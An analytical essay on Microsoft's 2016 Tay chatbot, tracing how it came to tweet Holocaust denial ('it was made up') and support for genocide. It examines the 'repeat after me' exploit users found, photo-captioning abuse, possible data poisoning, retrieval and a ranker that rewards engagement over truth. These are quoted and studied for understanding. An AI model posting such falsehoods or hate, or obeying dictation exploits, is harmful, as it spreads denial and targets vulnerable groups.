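# Tay's replies denying the Holocaust and endorsing genocide, March 2016: what was said and what produced it

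## What was Tay, and what did it say about the Holocaust and genocide?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and other services on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later. In that time it posted more than 96,000 tweets. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "it was made up". When another asked whether it supported genocide, it answered "i do indeed". Users had discovered that Tay would repeat text on request, and many of its worst tweets were copies made this way. These two replies do not look like copies, since neither question contains the words Tay used in its answer. It is harder to say what did produce them, and reporters were already giving different explanations the next day.

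### What Microsoft released

Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the team behind the Bing search engine. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, reported on launch day that they meant it to imitate how 18- to 24-year-olds write on social media. Its persona was roughly a teenage girl, with the phrase "zero chill" in its Twitter profile. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It also had profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, but did not respond to users there, according to *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. Microsoft already had a Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, which by Vanian's figure was talking to 15 million people on the social network Weibo.

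Microsoft advertised Tay as a bot that improved with use: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." This could mean that Tay learned about each user to personalise its replies to them, or that it learned things from users that it would later repeat to others. The rest of Microsoft's sentence promised a more personalised experience, and CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* listed what the bot would track about users who shared it: nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. Tay could remember these details without repeating one user's messages to another. A developer told BuzzFeed that talking to Tay would help it speak "to you" in a way that was "more appropriate and more relevant", which also fits the first meaning better. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, quoted this remark the next day and took it to mean that Tay drew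 on racist messages from some users when it answered others, which may be true but is not what the developer said.

Microsoft disclosed very little about how Tay worked. OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quoted the fullest account, which came from the bot's own website. Microsoft said there that it had built Tay using "relevant public data", artificial intelligence, and "editorial" material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. The main source was the public data, which the team said it had anonymised and then "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Microsoft did not say what the data were or who had written them, and Vanian noted that it also gave no detail about the type of AI.

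### Where a chatbot's sentences come from

So little has been disclosed about Tay that a given sentence could have reached Twitter in several ways, and most of the argument about Tay depends on distinguishing between them.

Echoing is the simplest. A user tells the bot to repeat a sentence, and the bot posts it as an echoed tweet. We can learn about the user from its content, but almost nothing about the bot except that nobody stopped it from posting the sentence. An undictated reply is any reply that does not copy text the user supplied.

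A program can use retrieval to produce a reply that no user dictated. It compares the incoming message with a large store of sentences, such as old tweets, and posts the one that scores as the best fit. Someone once wrote that sentence, quite possibly about another subject. In generation, the program composes the reply word by word, using a statistical model that estimates which word is likely to come next, given the message and the words so far. The finished sentence may be one that nobody has written before. A program can also post canned replies, which staff write in advance and which are triggered by a topic or phrase. A company might prepare one for a subject where it doesn't want the program to improvise.

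A system learns online if it changes its behaviour in response to new conversations while it is running. A retrieval system can do this by adding users' messages to its store, and a generating system can do it by adjusting its model based on them. Either can also run for a day without learning, using only the material it had at launch.

The replies that users didn't dictate could have come from people who talked to Tay that day ("Tay learned this from trolls") or from Microsoft's own data ("Tay found this in a tweet from 2014"). The posted words would look the same in either case. OnMSFT noticed on launch day that the bot sometimes repeated its own replies. A store of ready-made sentences would explain the repetition, but models that generate text also repeat themselves.

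### The two exchanges

The user @ExcaliburLost asked Tay about the Holocaust, Nazi Germany's murder of some six million Jews. The full question was "Did the Holocaust happen?" Tay's full reply was "it was made up", followed by a clapping-hands emoji.

Know Your Meme reproduces a screenshot showing the question, the answer and a time stamp of 10:25 PM on 23 March. Twitter displayed times in the viewer's time zone, so the exact time of the exchange is uncertain. It took place about two hours before the shutdown if the viewer was on the American east coast, or about six hours before if the viewer was in Britain. The screenshot also shows the question as 12 hours old, so the reply was still public half a day after Tay posted it.

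Press versions of this exchange differ only slightly. Several outlets added a capital letter to the answer that is not in the screenshot. IBTimes UK mentioned the clapping-hands emoji, as did *Microsoft pulls tweeting robot after it expresses admiration for Hitler*, from the Jewish news agency JTA. The Washington Times (2016) printed only the words. The omission matters a little because the applause makes the answer look like a gleeful endorsement, while the words alone might pass for a clumsy non sequitur. JTA probably did not report the emoji independently, since it credits the International Business Times for other tweets in the same story and describes the emoji in almost the same words as that outlet. A later essay on Tay, *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, also includes the emoji.

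The genocide exchange ran to two questions, both from @Baron_von_Derp. The Sociable's *How Microsoft’s AI chatbot ‘Tay’ turned incestuous Nazi accurately reflects our society* prints it in full. The user asked "Do you support genocide?" and Tay answered "i do indeed". The user then asked "of what race?" and Tay answered "you know me… mexican". (The Sociable begins the first answer with a capital I. Tay wrote almost entirely in lower case, so the capital is probably the editor's.)

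The differences between outlets are larger here. IBTimes UK, JTA and The Washington Times all reported that Tay supported genocide against Mexicans, but none of them quoted the exchange. That is a fair enough summary, but it combines two replies into a position that Tay never stated in one tweet. In the first reply, Tay simply answered yes to a yes-or-no question. It named a target only in the second, after the user had asked for one in a way that assumed there was a race to name. A program that had only learned to agree and then supply whatever answer was requested could have produced both replies without having anything like a view about Mexicans. That doesn't make the second answer any less ugly, and it leaves open where "mexican" came from, a question that the paraphrase hides.

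### The reply that may point the other way

Tay's answers about the Holocaust varied. *Microsoft deletes racist and antisemitic tweets from new Twitter bot 'Tay'*, an article in the JC (long known as the Jewish Chronicle), reported that another user asked Tay whether it thought the Holocaust was a lie. The bot replied "i don't believe it". The JC cited this as a sign that Tay's answers were "confused and mixed", which suggests that the newspaper read the reply as rejecting Holocaust denial.

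The reply "I don't believe it" can be read in more than one way. Depending on what "it" refers to, Tay either rejected the claim that the Holocaust was a lie or denied the Holocaust a second time. The phrase can also simply express surprise, without taking a position. The user's exact wording might have helped to choose between these readings, but the JC paraphrased the question and quoted only the answer.

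Comparing this reply with "it was made up" therefore doesn't show that Tay denied the Holocaust once and affirmed it once. Tay's inconsistency is plainer on other subjects. The Verge (2016) reported on 24 March that Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also said "i love feminism now", all within 15 hours. Tay had no settled position on feminism, and there is little reason to think it had one on the Holocaust.

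### The first reports

The stories of 24 March mostly treated the replies as opinions Tay had come to hold. The JC opened by reporting that the bot had denied the Holocaust and said it supported genocide. JTA put "It was made up" directly under its headline. In Fortune, Ingram (2016) wrote in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Tay "said the Holocaust never happened", but included neither the question nor Tay's actual words. The article suggested that at least part of the trouble was a design that repeated users' statements back to them, so a reader could easily have concluded that somebody had given Tay the denial to repeat. The Washington Times instead reported that Tay first replied with what others had told it and then "learned to espouse" racist and antisemitic views. Nobody at Fortune or The Washington Times had seen inside the system, and neither article traced the Holocaust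 reply to an earlier message.

Two reports were more careful about which tweets Tay had copied. The Verge searched through Tay's tweets and separated those in which the bot had copied a user from those that had "come out unprompted", meaning that nobody had dictated them. Its main example of an unprompted tweet, which The Guardian had picked out, was a reply to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IBTimes UK drew the same distinction with the same example, and one of its screenshots of "seemingly made up" tweets came from Business Insider. The Verge did not discuss the Holocaust or genocide replies. IBTimes UK reported both but did not say whether Tay had copied them from users.

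### The shutdown and Microsoft's explanations

Tay posted its last tweet that night just past midnight: "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". By morning Microsoft was deleting the offensive tweets, and it gave three explanations in different terms over the next two days.

Microsoft's first explanation was a short emailed statement, which The Verge added to its report at 10:52 on Thursday morning, New York time. Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" and said that "as it learns" some of its responses were inappropriate and "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". This comes close to saying that Tay learned the inappropriate responses from its users. Ingram's article in Fortune quoted a shortened version without the part about interactions, which made the learning alone seem to be at fault.

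By the early afternoon Microsoft had changed its account and blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also dates this second statement to the Thursday, and Walker was already objecting to it in an article published at 2:17 PM. He doubted the coordination, since plenty of people will send provocations to a chatbot without anyone organising them. For the two replies, the change in the mechanism Microsoft described seems more important than whether users coordinated. A bot that learns from its conversations may offend people who never tried to provoke it, whereas abuse of "commenting skills" sounds more like users operating a feature, though it is unclear what Microsoft meant by the phrase.

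On Friday 25 March, Peter Lee, the corporate vice president who ran Microsoft Research, wrote in the blog post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack", although the team had prepared for many other kinds of abuse. He said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. The account came back by mistake five days later and, by Know Your Meme's count, sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of which read "You are too fast, please take a rest". Microsoft then shut it down again.

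Lee did not describe the vulnerability. The BBC's *Tay* pointed this out at the time, but also said the apology had made it clear that Tay's views were a matter of "nurture, not nature". That goes further than what Lee said. Either a command that made the bot repeat whatever a user typed or a learning process that took in users' messages unchecked would count as a vulnerability, and Lee did not say which he meant. Only the second could have taught Tay to answer @ExcaliburLost as it did.

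## How did "repeat after me" work, and how much of the abuse does it explain?

Lee didn't name the vulnerability, but people outside Microsoft thought they had found it. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes about computer security, argued in *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on his blog flyingpenguin, that Tay had learned nothing from its abusers, who had dictated the tweets to it word for word. He compared this to recording your own voice, playing it back and blaming the tape recorder. Users certainly dictated tweets to Tay more than once. It is much less certain how many of the offensive tweets were produced this way, and Ottenheimer's evidence doesn't settle it.

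### An exchange in four messages

According to Ottenheimer, a user first wrote "repeat after me", and Tay replied with something like "I will do my best". The user then sent the sentence they wanted repeated, and Tay posted it. The user took a screenshot of only that last message, so to anyone who hadn't seen the thread, Microsoft's chatbot appeared to have posted a slur unprompted.

Ottenheimer called "repeat after me" a backdoor and likened it to a shop's card reader that still accepts the card its makers used for testing. By his account, the users who exploited it rarely bothered to delete their requests, so anyone who opened the thread on Twitter could read them. He urged people to demand the thread whenever someone cited an objectionable tweet.

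BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes how a user called @pinchicagoo first tried to draw an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay in ordinary conversation. Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues, so the user switched to "repeat after me". BuzzFeed wrote that many of the most glaring examples followed this pattern.

Tay's filters seem to have covered its own answers but not text it was repeating, which would reconcile two reports. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed that Tay had some filters for vulgarity and the like, while NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) reported that Tay apparently lacked the usual safeguard against repeating words such as "Hitler" or "genocide". Nobody outside the company could confirm this explanation, and Microsoft declined to tell NPR how it had written the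 algorithm.

Users could also put their own material into Tay's tweets by sending it photographs. Tay could circle a face in a photo and post a message over it, and BuzzFeed News showed the result when someone sent it a picture of Hitler. A screenshot on Know Your Meme shows a boastful message from Tay about "commenting on pics". When Microsoft complained that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", it may have meant this feature as well as "repeat after me", or even instead of it.

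### When users found the phrase

Russell Thomas, a doctoral candidate in computational social science at George Mason University, followed up Ottenheimer's lead by searching for "repeat after me" on Twitter and on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. He published his findings on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first /pol/ thread about Tay began at 11:00 on 23 March. At about 16:50 a Twitter user, @MacreadyKurt, discovered "repeat after me" by chance. Five minutes later @BASED_AN0N posted instructions on /pol/ and demonstrated that the trick worked.

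Thomas gave no time zone for these events, but he stamped several updates to his own post "PDT" (Pacific Daylight Time). Know Your Meme dates the first /pol/ post to around 2 pm Eastern time, which is 11 am Pacific. If Thomas's timeline is also in Pacific time, @MacreadyKurt found the phrase at about 7:50 pm Eastern, when Tay had been tweeting for more than eleven hours and had roughly four and a half left.

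That limits what dictation can explain. For nearly six hours after the first thread appeared, people on /pol/ were provoking Tay without the phrase. Know Your Meme counted more than 15 screenshots and 315 replies in that thread, and many of the messages users sent Tay were about favourite /pol/ themes, such as "Hitler did nothing wrong". Thomas judged that they were trolling "essentially at random" and that Tay "was not poisoned in the first few hours", though he noted that many of its replies had amused them. He illustrated this with a single exchange. His timeline gives only the earliest use of "repeat after me" that he could find. The phrase is an obvious one to try on a chatbot, and somebody may well have used it earlier without telling /pol/.

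### Whether the dictated sentences stayed in the system

If Tay stored and learned from the sentences it was told to repeat, it may have later used them in replies to people who never asked for them. This would be data poisoning, the corruption of a learning system through bad examples, and it would make "repeat after me" an indirect cause of tweets that nobody dictated.

Thomas at first believed that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where its words and phrases became "reusable and remixable", and that further trolling then reinforced them. Later the same day he added a note to Exploring Possibility Space saying he now thought this was wrong. He had searched for cases in which Tay reused dictated text and found none. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated the text only after the prompt, and the trolls then spread it through retweets and screenshots.

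BuzzFeed made the claim that Thomas withdrew, writing that Tay's AI absorbed the invective until the bot began to repeat it "on her own". It described the "repeat after me" game as a way of teaching Tay hate speech, but its examples were of the game itself. Evidence of absorption would be a phrase that one user dictated and Tay later produced for someone else. The phrase would have to be distinctive enough that Tay was unlikely to have picked it up elsewhere, which rules out "Hitler was right".

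Thomas's failure to find such a case is only modest evidence, because he was one person searching for a few hours, after Microsoft had spent much of the previous day deleting the worst tweets. He also did not think that poisoning was impossible in general. He quoted a developer whose own chatbot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after its launch. The developer could go through the bot's logs and had traced the change to one vitriolic user, but Thomas had no access to Tay's logs.

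### How many of the worst tweets were copies?

Ottenheimer gave the highest estimate of how much of the abuse came from "repeat after me". He wrote that he had analysed "tens of thousands" of tweets and that dictation was "almost always" the cause. Elsewhere he went further, saying that any objectionable statement began with someone saying "repeat after me".

The number is hard to interpret. Most of Tay's tweets were harmless, so he cannot have traced tens of thousands of offensive tweets to a source. He didn't say how many offensive tweets he had found, how he had picked them out, or how many of their threads he had opened. He posted what he called a "small non-random sample" of tweets and direct messages for others to check. The sample proves that dictation happened, but it can't show that dictation accounts for nearly all of the abuse.

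flyingpenguin also cited The Verge as having looked through almost 100,000 tweets and reached "the same conclusion". That isn't quite what The Verge reported. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that "many of the bot's nastiest utterances" were copies of what users had typed. Ottenheimer's quotation stops there, and so leaves out the tweets that The Verge found nobody had dictated.

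Two of these concerned Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic athlete who had come out as a transgender woman the year before. When people tweeted her former name at Tay, it sometimes called her a hero and sometimes wrote that she "isn't a real woman". The Verge said users had not asked Tay to repeat either phrase. The better-known example was the reply about Ricky Gervais. Ottenheimer dismissed it as an illogical sequence that The Guardian had stretched to find. Thomas, who agreed with him about nearly everything else, found the thread in Google's cache and accepted that it was not a case of "repeat after me".

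Other outlets attributed a smaller or vaguer share of the abuse to repetition than Ottenheimer did. The Guardian, in a passage that Thomas quotes, wrote that "in most cases" Tay was only repeating users' statements. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned, attributed many of the remarks to users' goading, and reported that in some instances people had commanded it to repeat slurs verbatim. Business Insider wrote that in "some — but not all — instances" people had elicited offensive comments by asking Tay to repeat them.

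Thomas doubted the last part. To him, Business Insider seemed to be using pictures that trolls had posted on social media rather than threads from Twitter, and a cropped picture can't show that nobody dictated the tweet. The objection is fair, but a picture without its thread can't show that somebody did dictate the tweet either. Ottenheimer's "almost always" and Business Insider's "not all" could also both be true if only a few of the offensive tweets were Tay's own. I would give more weight to The Verge's "many" than to either, because The Verge searched the tweets themselves while most readers still could, and it claimed no more than it could illustrate.

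Business Insider's caveat matters for the genocide reply in particular, because more than one tweet about genocide was circulating. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) described a call for genocide that contained slurs for black and Jewish people. It then credited Business Insider with the point that many of the really bad responses appeared to exploit "repeat after me". The sentence that Thomas quotes from Business Insider doesn't identify a particular tweet, so it can't be tied to one genocide screenshot rather than another, or assumed to cover them all. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists a tweet about putting black people in concentration camps separately from Tay's support for a "Mexican genocide". The concentration-camp tweet may be the one that the Post described, but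 even if somebody dictated it, that wouldn't show how Tay came to reply "i do indeed".

### Tweets that can be traced to a user

Few of Tay's individual tweets are documented with the thread around them. @pinchicagoo's exchange is the fullest example, and the demonstration that @BASED_AN0N posted on /pol/ is another. The Verge printed a screenshot of one deleted tweet and labelled it a "repeat after me" tweet.

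In other cases a user supplied the words, but it is less clear that the user told Tay to repeat them. The Express Tribune reported that @codeinecrazzy tweeted "jews did 9/11" at Tay, which responded "Okay ... jews did 9/11." The "Okay" reads like agreement to a request, but the newspaper didn't mention one. It also reported that Tay tweeted "feminism is cancer" in response to a user who had said the same. Perhaps "repeat after me" appeared earlier in both threads. Or Tay may sometimes have copied people without being told to, in which case the absence of the phrase from a thread wouldn't be enough to show that Tay composed the words itself.

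### Was the feature left over from an older chatbot?

Thomas thought a programmer had built in the echo. A command like "repeat after me" seemed to him too imperative for a system designed to chat. He guessed that engineers had used it for testing and forgotten to remove it, so he blamed poor quality control. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he proposed a more specific origin after a reader remarked that chatroom bots of the 1990s had a similar feature.

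The candidate was ALICE, a free chatbot program that works from hand-written rules in a format called AIML. Each rule pairs a pattern in the user's message with a reply. Thomas found a set of these rules online, derived from a 2001 version of ALICE, with one rule for "repeat after me" and another for "repeat this". He then typed both phrases into a working copy of ALICE on the web.

The result doesn't support Ottenheimer's title very well. ALICE answered "repeat after me" with three dots, and in the rule file he had found, the reply to that phrase was a request to have a conversation and "not play word games". ALICE repeated text only when it followed "repeat this", so the phrase that worked on Tay did not work on ALICE. ALICE also returned the text at once, whereas Tay, in Ottenheimer's description, agreed first and waited for another message. Microsoft could have rewritten ALICE's rules,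 but then the two chatbots would share little more than a repeat function.

Thomas inferred from this only that Tay used ALICE "or similar", and he had already warned readers that he had never seen Tay's code and might be wrong. When a commenter claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft, Thomas asked whether the team had used ALICE, but no answer appears on the page. Ottenheimer nevertheless presented Thomas's work as "scientific proof" that users had not compromised the AI.

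Peter Bright was more cautious in Ars Technica's *Tay, the neo-Nazi millennial chatbot, gets autopsied* (2016), noting that nobody outside Microsoft knew whether the echo was built in or learned. A built-in rule is the simpler explanation, since a program that picks its answers from stored sentences can't reproduce one it has never seen unless it has a rule for copying. But this is inferred from how such programs usually work, and Microsoft has never confirmed that Tay had such a rule.

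### Could an echo have produced the two replies?

The echo doesn't fit the Holocaust reply, whoever built it. If @ExcaliburLost had first written "repeat after me", Tay should have posted the question back. Nor could someone have cropped a dictated sentence out of the exchange, because it would have come just before Tay's tweet, where the screenshot on Know Your Meme shows the question. The same is true of "i do indeed".

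Dictation could still have contributed if Tay learned the denial from text that other users had made it repeat. Whether there was time for this depends on the time zone of the screenshot's 10:25 PM timestamp, which is uncertain. If it was British time, Tay denied the Holocaust at about 3:25 PM Pacific time, almost an hour and a half before @MacreadyKurt found the phrase. If it was New York time, the denial came two and a half hours after the instructions appeared on /pol/, long enough for Tay to have picked it up from a dictated tweet.

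## If nobody dictated them, where did the two replies come from?

The main reason to think that nobody dictated "It was made up" and "i do indeed" is that each reply answers the question above it and copies nothing from it. This argument depends on nobody having altered the wording in the screenshots, and on no other message having come between each question and Tay's reply. If both conditions hold, the echo procedure that Ottenheimer described did not produce either reply.

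Screenshots of tweets are easy to fake, and these are hard to check because Microsoft deleted the tweets. According to an encyclopedia article on Tay, The Washington Post also treated the Holocaust reply as not being a case of "repeat after me". The newspaper probably relied on the same exchange, so its account doesn't make the screenshot more reliable.

If the screenshots are reliable, Tay retrieved each reply, generated it, picked it up from users through online learning, or posted a canned reply. These possibilities predict different things, but they can overlap, since a program could retrieve a sentence it had stored from a user an hour before.

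### An old tweet

If Tay retrieved the replies from its original data, somebody wrote those exact words before 23 March. The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity, made the fullest case for this in *TayAndYou*, where he called the bot "toxic before human contact". He argued that Microsoft's training data already contained the abuse and that many of Tay's worst tweets were "historical". He thought Tay may not have learned online at all. He predicted that an analysis of the replies that had attracted the most attention would likely show that most were almost exact repeats of older tweets.

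Merity showed one example, an answer from Tay that seemed witty until he found the same response in a tweet from a month earlier. This is good evidence that Tay could reproduce an existing tweet, and that it hadn't learned that line from trolls on launch day. But the example wasn't offensive, and a single case can't support a claim about "most" of the notable replies.

Smerity guessed that Tay was a recurrent neural network, which generates a reply word by word, rather than a retrieval system. He attributed the copying to overfitting, meaning that the network had memorised parts of its training data. A near copy of an old tweet can therefore come from either kind of program.

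An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages, described it as a retrieval system. The commenter wrote that "Tay is a search engine", and no more to blame for its output than Google is when people manipulate its results. Thomas found this believable, but nobody has verified who the commenter was. By their own account, they had left Microsoft Research over the direction of the project, so they may not have known how the released version worked.

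Retrieval would easily explain both replies. People write "it was made up" about rumours, quotations and film plots, and "i do indeed" could answer almost any question that begins "do you". The follow-up, "you know me… mexican", reads like part of a friendly conversation, perhaps about somebody's background or choice of food. A program searching for a reply to "of what race?" could have found it in an exchange that had nothing to do with genocide. This is only a guess, but it shows how Tay could have named a target without anyone having written a hateful sentence.

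Finding an earlier tweet that said "it was made up" would prove very little about whether Tay retrieved the reply, because somebody had certainly tweeted those words before March 2016. The tweet would be stronger evidence if it also had the same clapping-hands emoji or answered a question about the Holocaust. Merity didn't offer a match for either reply.

### How XiaoIce chose its answers

Microsoft has never published Tay's design, but it has published the design of XiaoIce, its Chinese chatbot. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that first collects possible replies and then ranks them.

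The candidates come from three sources. XiaoIce takes up to 400 replies from a database of messages paired with replies, which Microsoft gathered from social networks, forums, news comments and XiaoIce's own past conversations. It takes up to 400 more sentences from a database of public lectures and news quotations. A neural network also composes up to 20 replies word by word. A ranking program then scores every candidate on how well it suits the user's message, the conversation so far and XiaoIce's persona. For replies from the paired database, it also compares the user's message with the one the stored reply originally answered.

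XiaoIce picks its reply at random from the candidates that score above a set threshold. Two users who ask the same question can therefore get different answers even if the system has learned nothing in between. If Tay worked this way, random selection would be enough to explain its contradictory tweets about feminism.

The system described in 2018 differed from the one that existed when Microsoft released Tay. Zhou and colleagues date the neural generator to XiaoIce's fifth generation, in August 2017, and list retrieval as the basis of ordinary chat in earlier generations. China Daily's *Hello, is it me you're looking for?* (2015), published three months before Tay's release, likewise reported that XiaoIce searched Bing's data for similar questions and picked the best-fitting answer that people had already given online. The article also said that the bot used an artificial neural network,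 but such a network can help choose among existing sentences without writing new ones.

Applying any of this to Tay is an inference. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) states that Microsoft re-engineered XiaoIce into Tay. The paper supports this claim by quoting Peter Lee, who wondered whether "an AI like this" would be as captivating in a different culture. Lee was asking about the audience, and Microsoft could have tested that by reusing XiaoIce's code or by writing an entirely new program.

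The two bots also came from different parts of the company. The head of Microsoft's Application and Services Group East Asia wrote in Nautilus that his group had created XiaoIce, while Fastco.Design reported that Microsoft developed Tay at its Future Social Experience (FUSE) lab, under Lili Cheng. But teams in one company do share software, and the "public data" and "editorial" material mentioned on Tay's website resemble XiaoIce's databases and staff-written replies. Retrieval is therefore only a reasonable first guess for how Tay worked.

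Later remarks from Microsoft staff don't help to test the guess. Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng* quotes Cheng as saying that "the lesson of Tay isn't that bots are bad" and that designers should think more about the people who use them. Fastco.Design described the technology only as "natural language processing", a term that covers all four possible sources. Fortune (2016) reported that Lee had insisted the hostile tweets did not represent "how we designed Tay", but Lee did not explain the design.

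### A sentence composed on the spot

A model trained on tweets to generate text should give short, generic and inconsistent answers. Common phrases are likely in many different conversations, so the model will often produce them. Zhou and colleagues found that XiaoIce's neural generator often produced well-formed but short replies. They also describe a simpler model without a fixed persona, which answered "16 and you?" when asked how old it was and "18" when asked for its age.

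Both of Tay's replies fit this description. "I do indeed" is a very generic answer, and if "i don't believe it" was a rejection of Holocaust denial, Tay was also inconsistent about the Holocaust. But people also post short, generic tweets and disagree with one another, so replies taken from a store of their tweets would show the same pattern. We can't tell from the wording of the two replies whether Tay composed them or found them.

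Tay's claim that Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism", is a better test because it is longer and much stranger. It is also the best documented of the replies that nobody dictated, because Thomas found the thread it appeared in.

Thomas thought that Tay had generated this sentence. In Exploring Possibility Space he suggested that the program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism from a large body of text and then wrongly applied the combination to Gervais. If the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, he speculated, Tay might have used the same sentence structure to say that Gervais had learned religion from Jesus, "the inventor of Christianity". His explanation is plausible, but a person could easily have tweeted the sentence first as a joke or an insult. Thomas didn't report looking for an exact match from before 23 March, which would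 be strong evidence of copying because the sentence is unlikely to arise twice independently.

The Gervais tweet is relevant to the Holocaust and genocide replies mainly as a precedent. An ordinary question led Tay to bring up Hitler in a thread where nobody had told it what to write, so the offensiveness of the other two replies doesn't show that users dictated them.

### Something users taught it that day

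The most familiar explanation is that trolls taught Tay to deny the Holocaust. If Tay was learning from users as it talked to them, we would expect to find that somebody sent it the phrase before it used the phrase with somebody else, and that its answers to the same questions got worse over the day.

Several publications have described Tay as working this way. A week after the launch, MIT Technology Review (2016) wrote that Microsoft had designed the system to incorporate text from its interactions with users into replies and tweets. The magazine objected to calling this "learning" and described it as recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) likewise says that users sent Tay racist messages and the model trained on them. Neither account gives an example of Tay repeating one user's sentence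 to another.

In Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016), Dennis Mortensen, the head of a company that made an AI assistant for scheduling meetings, argued that Tay probably used a constantly updated body of text that included its exact conversations with users. He reasoned that a bot with a fixed store of sentences couldn't have discussed the weather or that day's news. Mortensen had no inside knowledge of Tay and based his argument on Microsoft's public description and its work on XiaoIce.

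His argument shows why Microsoft might have wanted fresh data, but the company could have got it from news sites or selected Twitter accounts without using what people told Tay. XiaoIce is better evidence for him, because Microsoft did reuse that chatbot's conversations on a huge scale. Zhou and colleagues wrote that by May 2018 the company had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from them, and that 70% of XiaoIce's replies then came from its own past conversations. But they don't say how soon a new conversation could be reused, and they describe a filtering step before a pair enters the database. Weekly updates, for example, would be quick enough for a bot that runs for years but couldn't have affected Tay within 16 hours.

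If Tay did learn immediately, trolls had enough time to teach it the denial. If Thomas's timeline is in Pacific time, the first /pol/ thread appeared more than four hours before the Holocaust reply, even on the earliest reading of the screenshot's time stamp. Trolls could have taught Tay by denying the Holocaust in ordinary messages, without using "repeat after me". But an earlier message containing "it was made up" wouldn't prove much, because the phrase is so common. Stronger evidence would be a user telling Tay that the Holocaust "was made up", with the clapping hands, shortly before Tay repeated it to someone else.

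It is also hard to tell whether Tay's answers got worse. Reporters described a decline over the day, but more trolls were arriving and asking more provocative questions, which would have produced more offensive tweets even from a bot that never changed. A test would compare Tay's morning and evening answers to the same question. The two recorded answers about the Holocaust don't allow this comparison, because the users asked different questions and the JC gave no time for "i don't believe it".

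### A reply written in advance

Tay had some canned replies. *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions prepared responses on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, a black man whom a New York police officer put in a chokehold in 2014. The clearest published example is about Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the video game industry. Several users who mentioned it got nearly identical replies, one of which read "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly."

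Exploring Possibility Space took the Gamergate reply to be a rule against trolling that overrode Tay's usual way of answering. The Washington Post suspected instead that staff had begun influencing or editing Tay's tweets during the day. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* reports such editing as fact and says it prompted a protest under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. People at Microsoft probably wrote the Gamergate line, either before or during the launch, because a program drawing freely on Twitter's opinions about Gamergate would be unlikely to give so many users the same tidy statement about equality.

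The Holocaust reply doesn't look like a prepared one, because it's very hard to believe that anyone at Microsoft would have written "it was made up" for that purpose. XiaoIce's prepared replies are evasive, such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?", and it uses them when a message contains improper content or it can't find a valid answer. Tay may have been using a similar reply when it told @pinchicagoo that it wasn't one to comment on such issues. If so, its designers either hadn't made the Holocaust a trigger for evasion or had defined the trigger too narrowly to catch @ExcaliburLost's question.

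"I do indeed" is a less clear case. Microsoft's writers would not have scripted a statement in favour of genocide, but they could have written a cheerful yes for general use, which the program then attached to a question they never anticipated. If so, other users should have received "i do indeed" in reply to harmless questions. A complete set of Tay's tweets would make this easy to check, but Microsoft hasn't published one.

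### Does a fitting answer show a belief?

Tay may have produced "It was made up" without understanding the question or having formed an opinion, even though the reply fits the question so well. An early version of Tay's Wikipedia entry gave the reply as an example of "more sophistication" than simple repetition. On the entry's talk page, *Talk:Tay (chatbot)* (2016), an editor objected that Tay might only have matched one string of text with another. The editor suggested that obeying "repeat after me" could even have been the more sophisticated behaviour, because the program had to act on the phrase's meaning, and added, "We have no way of knowing."

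Zhou and colleagues' method for training XiaoIce's ranker shows how a program can produce fitting answers without regard to truth. People rated sample replies from 0 to 2, giving 0 to replies that were irrelevant or likely to end the conversation, and 2 to those that suited XiaoIce's persona and would probably delight the user and keep the conversation going. They didn't rate whether a reply was true. If a user asks whether something happened, "yes, it did" and "it was made up" are equally relevant, and the more provocative answer may well be better at keeping people talking. The head of XiaoIce's group boasted in Nautilus that the bot would try to "cover it up" when it didn't know much about a topic.

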